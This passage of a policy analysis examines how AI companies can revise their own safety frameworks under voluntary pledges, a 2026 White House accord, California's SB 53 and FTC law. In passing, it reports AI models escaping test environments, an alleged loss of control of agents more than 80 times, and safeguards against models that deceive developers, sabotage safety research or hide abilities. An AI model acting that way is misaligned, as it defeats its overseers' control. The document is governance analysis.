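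The companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, but each signatory wrote its own and kept the power to rewrite it, including the thresholds that determine when it must not develop or deploy a model. For example, suppose a company decides not to accept more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe. It then builds a model for which it estimates the chance at 3 in 10,000 and finds no way to reduce it. Under the Seoul text, it must not release the model or develop it further. But if it first raises its threshold to 5 in 10,000 and publishes its reasons, it can release the model and still claim to have kept the joint pledge.

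The Seoul text offers a partial check on this. Companies "should" define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their own governments "as appropriate", and should explain how they chose the thresholds. A company that raised a threshold just before a release would be expected to explain why, which would be awkward, but it would not need anyone's consent.

OpenAI's case shows that a joint pledge does little to fix what a company commits to. OpenAI met the Paris deadline with its first framework, which was older than the Seoul pledge. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI wrote for Paris, told governments that a revised version would follow later in the year. It also accurately described the limits then in force on release and development, including a rule that OpenAI could continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after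 safeguards was "high" or below. Two months later the company replaced the system of risk levels those limits depended on. It had announced the rewrite in advance and published a changelog, so it can fairly claim to have followed the Seoul procedure.

The general case for revisable text is especially strong here, because one set of bad thresholds agreed by sixteen companies and two states would have been very hard to correct. Letting companies write their own also produced a dozen attempts that outsiders could compare. But this defence is stronger for the first version of a framework than for later ones. A government could ask a company to give notice before loosening a threshold it has already chosen, and the government would not need to know the right threshold to do so.

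### The accord of September 2026

The companies that signed the 2026 accord promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The clause about hacking followed a run of such incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments.

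The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it and leaves the companies to judge what morality requires if they later regret signing.

The 2026 accord also covers fewer companies than the earlier pledges. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 and Seoul pledges. When a government starts again with a new text, any earlier signatory can drop out by not signing it, without having to withdraw from the old one.

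The auditors are the main advance on 2023, when nobody checked whether companies kept their pledges. Auditors who do their work well could see what Wang and colleagues could not, including how a company protects its weights, if the company counts that among its controls. But the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could hire six auditors who ask different questions. The auditors will report to the board, and the quoted passages don't require anything to be published, so researchers who repeated the 2025 study on this accord might find just as little evidence.

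Auditing matters especially for a joint pledge because each signatory's willingness to keep it may depend on whether the others do. Suppose each of the six companies would maintain strict controls only if it believed that all five rivals were doing so too. If it gives each rival an 80 per cent chance of complying, independently of the rest, the chance that all five comply is only 33 per cent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If credible audits raised the figure for each rival to 97 per cent, the chance would be 86 per cent (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Audits can have this effect only if rivals learn the results, so reporting only to each company's own board would not be enough.

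Companies might therefore want to share information, and the accord provides for regular meetings to set standards. These meetings carry a legal risk that a company's own pledge does not. Crowell & Moring warn that they may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A signatory's lawyers may advise it against learning enough about its rivals' safeguards to trust them.

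### What has happened since the signing

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. After its first meeting, Clayton described "a protocol and path" for making sure that companies carry out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul text had such an overseer, although the task force has no stated power to punish a company that breaks a voluntary promise.

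The first dates came two months later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the White House's account of a 3 December meeting with the signatories. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. At the time of the meeting, the White House had not announced that any company had completed a layer.

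The timetable makes the promise easier to check, since it sets 1 January as the date by which a company should have an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have to judge each company against whatever rules it already has. The accord's weakest verb also applies to the board committee, the only body in the accord whose job is to make the company fix what the auditors find.

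The government's other ways of applying pressure may do more to hold the companies to the accord than its wording does. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several leading AI companies. Clayton has said the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company that ignored the accord now would give these officials a reason to ask for something stricter. But Trump has made clear that he does not want politics to hold back the industry, so a company may doubt that he would follow through.

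This pressure could also fade quickly. The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last date in the timetable. Until then, each signatory has a strong reason to look cooperative. If the report recommends no new rules, the companies will benefit less from keeping the accord, and the quoted terms would not make it harder for them to let it lapse.

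## California's SB 53: a law that enforces documents companies may rewrite

No court can enforce the White House accord or the pledges that came before it. California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which since 1 January 2026 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the companies still write these frameworks and can rewrite them.

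*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces the law to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which would have created a regulatory system for preventing AI catastrophes. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a policy. The legislature declared a more modest aim in SB 53, "to create more transparency", and acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

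### Who must publish a framework

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally powerful model and revenue of $400 million must publish a basic report on each new model and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to adopt a framework or follow one.

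A large developer's framework must deal with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

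The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. Another subject is how the company revisits and updates the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates", so California has made a revision clause compulsory. The law sets neither the thresholds nor the required strength of the safeguards, so a company with lax rules can comply by describing them accurately and following them.

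### What the law does about changes

Large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" their frameworks. The words "comply with" make a company's own policy a legal duty. Developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

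The law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company is the first to judge whether a change is material. If it regards a significant change as a minor clarification, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in 2025, it might publish no justification. The attorney general would then have to find the change and argue that it was material.

SB 53 can punish a company for publishing a strict safety framework and then ignoring it. This is a real gain, since outsiders had no legal remedy under the voluntary frameworks alone. But the law doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework first. The company doesn't need outside approval or have to give advance notice, and the law sets no standard for how it justifies the change.

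Companies may also be weakening their commitments to match the legal minimum. Microsoft attributed the twelve months and 30 days in its revised clause to regulatory obligations, and both intervals match those in California's law. Google DeepMind's switch from a yearly update to a yearly review also matches what SB 53 requires, though Google's reason is less clear.

### Amending a rule just before a release

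Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon unless outside experts have tried and failed to break the safeguards. The company has a model almost ready to sell.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Finds that the model crosses the threshold and that experts can break the safeguards | Compliance with whatever the framework prescribes at this point |
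| 15 March | Amends the framework to allow release if staff monitor how customers use the model | Publication of the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| 16 March | Releases the model | A transparency report no later than the release, with summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
| 14 April | Reaches the deadline for the amendment | The new text and justification must be public by now |

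For 29 days, people could use the model while the company's website still displayed the rule against releasing it. An alert reader might notice a dangerous capability in the transparency report, but the company need only summarise the tests there and may redact details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

If the company meets both deadlines, it has probably obeyed the law. The attorney general could still look for a breach in how it got there:

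- The old framework may have required something before release, such as tighter security as soon as a model crossed the threshold. If the company did nothing between 10 and 15 March, the later amendment wouldn't excuse it.
- The company may have skipped its own procedure for changes. If the framework requires board approval and the chief executive acted alone, the old rule was arguably still in force on 16 March.
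- The new text was not yet public when the company released the model, so the attorney general could argue that the published rule still applied. The company would answer that the 30-day period assumes a change can take effect before publication. The company's reading seems more natural, although the law doesn't settle the point expressly.
- The company may have misled people. It might have announced on 16 March that the release complied with "our framework", knowing that readers would find the old one, or it might have justified the amendment by new science when internal messages referred only to a sales deadline.

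The last allegation would rest on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer's statements about following its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim isn't protected. Because the exemption applies only to statements, a company that fails to follow its framework can't rely on it, though good faith might persuade a court to impose a smaller penalty.

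Under SB 53, the attorney general could not object that the new rule was too weak. The company could replace expert testing with monitoring it knew to be much less effective, as long as it explained this honestly.

### Penalties and people who can act

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. If delaying a model would cost such a company $50 million in sales (an invented figure), it would be $49 million better off releasing on time and paying the maximum fine for one violation. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might find several in a single release, but it would need to find 50 at the maximum penalty to cancel the gain.

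In the cost model, SB 53 does little to raise L, the expected legal cost of dropping a pledge. It probably does more to raise p, the chance that people notice, because the company must publish the change and its reason for it.

SB 53 also raises I, the internal cost, by strengthening the position of safety staff. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company has done about them. Officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, unless a report accuses one of them. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may award legal fees. These employees are the most likely to know whether the company changed a threshold because of new evidence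 or because a model had failed a test.

Customers, rivals and watchdogs have no such right. If they think a company has broken its framework, they can take their evidence to the attorney general, who may or may not act.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, reported that Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish such a plan under SB 53. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. Both companies kept their older voluntary policies.

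| Document | What it promises | How the company may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Regular reports on risk, and a duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals | The board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the new text is public by the day it takes effect |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (for SB 53) | An account of how Anthropic assesses and manages catastrophic risks | SB 53 requires, at a minimum, a yearly review and publication of material changes with reasons within 30 days |
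| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | No release of a High model without sufficient safeguards, and a halt to development of a Critical one until OpenAI has specified safeguards | An internal safety group recommends and the company's leaders decide, with no promise to publish |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (for SB 53 and the EU code) | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels | The legal department oversees changes, and OpenAI publishes material ones with reasons within 30 days |

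Anthropic gives the public better notice in its voluntary policy than in its document for regulators, because in the policy it promises faster publication than California requires. OpenAI promises publication only in the document it wrote for regulators.

OpenAI's governance framework covers some subjects more broadly than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It includes harmful manipulation, for example, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. But the duties are vaguer. The highest cyber tier closely resembles the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development. The governance framework contains no explicit duty to halt, although it suggests that continued development needs approval. OpenAI also does not quantify "acceptable" risk, and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An attorney general would find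 it easier to prove that OpenAI had missed a stated test than that it had failed to exercise holistic judgment.

OpenAI's process for changing the governance framework also suggests that the document was written with compliance in mind. Safety staff can propose an update, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may not include the power to veto them.

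Having two documents is defensible, because a company that could be fined for missing any goal it published would publish fewer and easier goals. OpenAI says it uses its voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it preserved developers' flexibility in carrying out their safety measures. But the promises outsiders care about most may stay in the document that the law does not enforce.

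It is debatable whether a company that names one document as its legal framework must also comply with its voluntary policy. The law defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies both fit that description. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and its governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it approves releases. An attorney general could argue that both documents are enforceable. OpenAI would reply that the law requires "a" framework and that it has identified one. Either way, the ban on misleading statements applies to what a company writes about catastrophic risk in either document.

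Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would keep companies from abandoning their transparency commitments "quietly", but the law still lets companies withdraw commitments openly. About two months after publishing its SB 53 compliance framework, Anthropic openly withdrew the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It could have done the same if the promise had been in the framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

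The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned a rule that OpenAI had interpreted rather than amended. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had not yet issued its governance framework, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding.

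OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, had already given this interpretation. In it, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. It does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

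The interpretation matters because OpenAI conceded in the same report that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against a misaligned model. The monitoring reviewed the model's activity after it happened, so it could not prevent harm. If the framework did require safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had them.

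Even on OpenAI's interpretation, its case that the model fell short was arguable but not secure. The company had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks, which supports OpenAI's case. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

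Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI should have either followed it or updated it before the release. Under SB 53, OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition on 4 February, released the model the next day and published its reasons by 6 March. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

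OpenAI took a greater legal risk by interpreting its rule than it would have by amending it. If the autonomy condition was already part of the rule, OpenAI had nothing to amend. But if the condition was new, OpenAI may have broken the old rule, and explaining the new one in a system card may not have satisfied the duty to publish a modified framework. A similar complaint might be harder to bring now that OpenAI has named the vaguer governance framework as its framework under SB 53.

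The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding or penalty appears to have followed.

### California's case against OpenAI

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an enforcement action under SB 53 for breach of a framework, but California had sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already announced an investigation, and he served a subpoena around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

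Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

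These older laws give Bonta some advantages. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky conduct. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation. He can also argue that OpenAI's conduct was dangerous even if its framework allowed it. SB 53 leaves these options open because its duties add to those under other laws.

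The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack triggered no disclosure rule. Under the law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

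*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, warned that the new requirements could protect established developers by raising costs for smaller ones, though he accepted that they might also be necessary.

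Whatever OpenAI's motives for the request, if the legislature required monitoring directly, a company could not remove the duty by editing its framework or a blog post, which is where OpenAI put its own monitoring rules in August.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 also regulate frontier models. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes these two states and California as moving towards "a common baseline". If that baseline includes California's rule on revisions, a company could comply in all three states by publishing one amended document and one set of reasons for the changes.

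Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. In the example of the biological weapons rule, an auditor with access to internal records could establish that the failed test came on 10 March and the amendment five days later. That would help an official judge whether the company's justification was honest. But an auditor who only checks conduct against the current text would find that the March release complied. Audits will restrain revisions more if auditors also examine why a company changed its rules and which version applied when it tested each model.

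The EU code of practice gives a regulator earlier notice. In the example, the company would have to send the AI Office the new text within the code's limit of five business days, by 22 March, more than three weeks before California's deadline for telling the public. Both dates come after the release, so neither rule requires the company to delay it.

The public may see less under the European arrangement. OpenAI's governance framework is its complete framework for California, but only a summary of the Safety and Security Framework it maintains under the EU code. A European regulator can therefore examine changes that ordinary readers cannot. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI also commits to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. This gives the AI Office a reason to revisit a release decision,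 whereas SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model.

### Federal proposals to replace state law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But an executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute, and California has continued to investigate AI companies. Attorney General Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

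Congress does not appear to have enacted a law that displaces SB 53. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) places it in the same week as OpenAI's proposal for a national law. That proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), called for a federal framework based on state safety laws. The Institute for Security + Technology, which published Khan's analysis, explains that this "reverse federalism" would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into national law.

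The effect on companies' pledges would depend on what Congress replaced the state rules with. A federal law that copied SB 53 would still require companies to follow their published frameworks and, unless Congress changed that part, still let them amend those frameworks first. If Congress displaced the state rules without imposing an equivalent duty, the frameworks would be voluntary again. California already lets a company meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least equivalent, but that option does not cover the duty to comply with a framework.

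OpenAI writes that it will update its governance framework as its processes and "regulatory requirements change". If Congress removed the requirements, OpenAI could cut the framework back without breaking any promise in it.

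## Consumer-protection law: when changing a promise is deceptive

Whatever Congress does about SB 53, American companies must also obey older consumer-protection laws. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most lines of business, and every state has a similar law. These laws apply when a company misleads customers by what it says or doesn't say. They neither require a company to make a safety pledge nor stop it from changing one.

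### What counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether they buy a product or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

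Courts treat a vague boast such as "we care deeply about safety" as puffery, which isn't deceptive, because no reasonable person would rely on it as a fact. A claim such as "outside experts test every model before we release it" can be deceptive if it's false, because an investigator can check whether the tests took place.

Materiality is harder to establish for a safety framework. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety matter to consumers, but a company can try to rebut that presumption. Parents choosing a chatbot care whether it might encourage a child to self-harm, but they may never have asked whether its developer would pause training if a model reached a biological weapons threshold.

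Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even if they aren't deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

### How Gateway Learning changed its privacy policy

The FTC first applied these rules to a revised policy in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products to parents. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), reproduces the company's December 2001 privacy policy. In it, Gateway said that it did not "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and that it did not give anyone information about children under 13.

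In the policy's revision clause, headed "Will this policy change?", Gateway said it would notify customers on its website or by email if it made a material change to its practices, and that they could then opt out. It also advised them to check the policy for changes.

In April 2003 Gateway began renting its customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with the age range and sex of their children. It didn't change its privacy policy until 20 June. The new policy allowed Gateway to give customers' contact details to "reputable companies" unless the customers objected, and Gateway applied it to information it already held. It didn't otherwise notify customers of the change. Gateway had earned about $4,608 from the rentals when it suspended them around 1 July.

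| Charge | Legal ground | The FTC's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promises | Deception | Gateway had told customers it would not share their information without consent, or children's information at all, and did both |
| Retroactive change | Unfairness | Gateway applied the looser policy to information it had collected under the stricter one |
| Missing notice | Deception | Gateway had promised to notify customers of material changes, but posted the new text without indicating that anything had changed |

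The FTC did not charge Gateway over its opening promise to treat information "with discretion, care and respect", which was probably puffery.

Gateway's right to revise failed to protect it for two reasons. First, Gateway had promised notice of changes, and in the FTC's view it did not keep that promise by posting a new text that readers would have had to compare with the old one. Second, the unfairness charge didn't depend on the revision clause. Customers had given their details under the old terms and could not take them back. In its analysis of the settlement, the FTC (2004) objected that the new practice "directly contradicted" what Gateway had promised when it collected the information. A broader clause, allowing changes without notice, would have removed the third charge but probably not the unfairness charge.

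Gateway settled and gave up $4,600. The final order (FTC, 2004) barred it from sharing the older information unless customers actively agreed, whereas Gateway's own clause had offered them only a chance to object. The order also barred the company from applying later material changes retroactively without consent. The order bound only Gateway, and when Visa asked about its wider effect, the FTC (2004) replied that the order did not alter the separate privacy rules for financial institutions. No court tested the FTC's reasoning, but the agency used it again in 2023 against 1Health.io, a genetic-testing company that had loosened its rules on sharing data.

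### The warning of February 2024

FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI in a blog post on 13 February 2024. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair* (2024), they warned companies against loosening their data practices and disclosing the change only through a retroactive amendment to their terms. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* quotes their warning that a firm which "reneges on its user privacy commitments risks running afoul of the law".

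The post was about data, but the pressure it discusses also applies to safety pledges. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) describes AI developers' powerful business incentive to rewrite their own privacy policies.

The post may no longer represent the FTC's view. The agency has had new leadership since January 2025, and Wired reported in March 2025 that the FTC had removed more than 300 business-guidance posts from the Biden years. But a staff blog post never had legal force of its own. The FTC's authority comes from Section 5, a statute, so it can bring another case like Gateway whether or not the post stays online.

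### Four changes to a safety pledge

Suppose a company sells subscriptions to an AI model and says on its safety page that outside experts test every model before release. A revision clause at the bottom lets the company change the page.

*The company breaks the pledge while the page is still up.* It releases a model that no outsider has tested. This is the easiest case for a regulator, and the revision clause is no defence because the company has revised nothing. Investigators would need dated copies of the page, the release date and the testing records. They would also want evidence that the claim mattered to buyers, such as a sales presentation that featured it or a customer survey.

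*It changes the pledge openly for future models.* In January the company announces that its own staff, instead of outsiders, will test new models from June. Each statement is accurate for the models it covers, so a regulator would have little basis for a deception claim unless internal documents showed that the company had never meant to keep using outsiders, or the company still advertised outside testing after June.

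*The company changes the pledge silently.* The new page is accurate, so the regulator must base its deception claim on something else. If the company had promised notice or a changelog, the third Gateway charge fits well. If it hadn't, the regulator would have to argue that the company misled customers by omission when it didn't tell them it had dropped the promise. Emails about how to avoid attention would help the regulator's case, as would evidence that customers still believed the old promise.

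A company can also mislead people in its changelog, for example by describing the removal of a promise as a "minor clarification". A consumer case over Anthropic's wording for version 2.1 would be weak, though, since the policy's changelog recorded the dropped commitment and few people are likely to have bought a subscription because of that commitment.

*It changes the pledge after customers have bought in reliance on it.* Suppose 10,000 customers chose the service for its outside testing and paid $240 each for a year. After four months the company drops the testing and moves everyone to an untested model. Each customer has eight months left, worth $160, or $1.6 million in total. This is the closest of the four to Gateway's retroactive change. Announcing the change openly might not cure it, because the customers have already paid. A refund might, since anyone who objected could leave without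 loss. The regulator would need to know how many people relied on the pledge, what they paid and how easily they could switch.

### Where the comparison with personal data fails

Gateway could have divided its records at 20 June 2003, keeping the old promise for older customers and applying the new policy to everyone else. An AI company can rarely do this, because the same model serves all its customers. If it promised not to release a model, it can't keep that promise to some customers and break it to others. It could keep an older model available, but that wouldn't reduce the danger from the new one.

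Consent also works differently for safety commitments. A parent can agree to let a company share her address, but she can't accept a higher chance of a pandemic on everyone else's behalf. Most of the people at risk from a dangerous model may never have bought anything from its developer. Because Section 5 protects consumers, a regulator may have to base a case about catastrophic risk on a much smaller injury, such as the price of a subscription.

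The benefits of changing a safety commitment are also harder to dismiss. Gateway's customers gained little when it rented out its mailing list, but a company that replaces a poor safety test with a better one may protect its customers. If the FTC treated every such change as unfair, it would discourage companies from correcting their mistakes.

### Disclaimers and promises about the future

The FTC and the courts judge a statement by the overall impression it gives, and accurate small print doesn't make up for a misleading headline. A company accused of deception therefore may not succeed by arguing that its revision clause warned everyone. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court found a mailing deceptive even though its small print was true. The mailing contained small cheques, usually for $3.50, that looked like refunds or rebates. The small print disclosed that anyone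 who cashed a cheque was signing up for a monthly internet service.

A revision clause is a particularly poor disclaimer for a company that is breaking its current pledge, because it warns readers that the text may change, not that the company may ignore it in the meantime. The clause is more useful to a company that has openly changed its pledge. A reasonable reader may take the pledge as a description of present policy if the clause appears right beside it, but probably won't if the company advertises the pledge as firm and puts the clause in an appendix.

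The general law of fraud treats a promise as false only if the speaker did not intend to keep it when making it, so a later change of mind is not enough. Nothing suggests that Google was insincere about weapons in 2018, so abandoning the pledge almost seven years later was not by itself deceptive. On this view, OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power would be deceptive if documents from July 2023 showed that managers never planned to provide it, but not if they planned to and then found better uses for the chips. Even if the promise was insincere, a regulator would have to explain why it mattered to consumers.

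The Gateway complaint seems to go further, because the FTC did not allege that the company had planned from the start to rent out its lists. One explanation is that "We do not sell, rent or loan" described a practice and became false in April 2003. However, the FTC also treated the policy as a claim about what Gateway "would" do, so it may be willing to call a broken promise deceptive without proof of bad faith. Until a court settles the question, a safety claim about the present ("we monitor all training") is easier to enforce than one about the future ("we will pause").

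### *Kasky v. Nike* and who may sue

Companies also have a constitutional defence. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much that turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A company that publishes its views on AI risk could claim that they are political speech.

In the 1990s Nike answered accusations about conditions in its Asian factories with press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletics directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, alleging that Nike had made false claims about matters such as wages and safety. Nike argued that its statements were not commercial speech, but in 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that they were. The court considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike was a business addressing likely buyers, and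 it was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales.

The court did not decide whether the claims were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without resolving the constitutional question, and the parties then settled.

An AI company's claim that it monitors its models fits the Kasky test well if it appears on a page for business customers, but less well if it appears in a framework written mainly for regulators and researchers. Amodei's essays of 2026 largely argue for new laws, which is political speech. But the California court refused to let Nike protect factual claims by mixing them with public debate, so a false statement about Anthropic's practices in such an essay might still count as commercial if the company made it partly to win customers.

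Kasky could not bring the same case today. He sued on behalf of the public without claiming any loss of his own, and California voters stopped private plaintiffs from doing that when they passed Proposition 64 in November 2004. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2011 the state's supreme court held, in a case about locks wrongly labelled as made in the USA, that buyers can meet this condition if a false claim led them to buy. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue without such a loss, while only the FTC can enforce Section 5.

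The rule on losses may matter to four non-profits, including Public Citizen, that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a series of incidents in which AI models acted outside human control. The non-profits may be able to rely on a 2023 ruling that an organisation loses money or property if it diverts its own resources to counter an unfair practice.

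### State lawsuits over safety claims

California's own suit against OpenAI doesn't depend on such an argument and is close to the first of the four situations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves that the assurances were false when OpenAI made them, the company's right to revise its framework will hardly matter.

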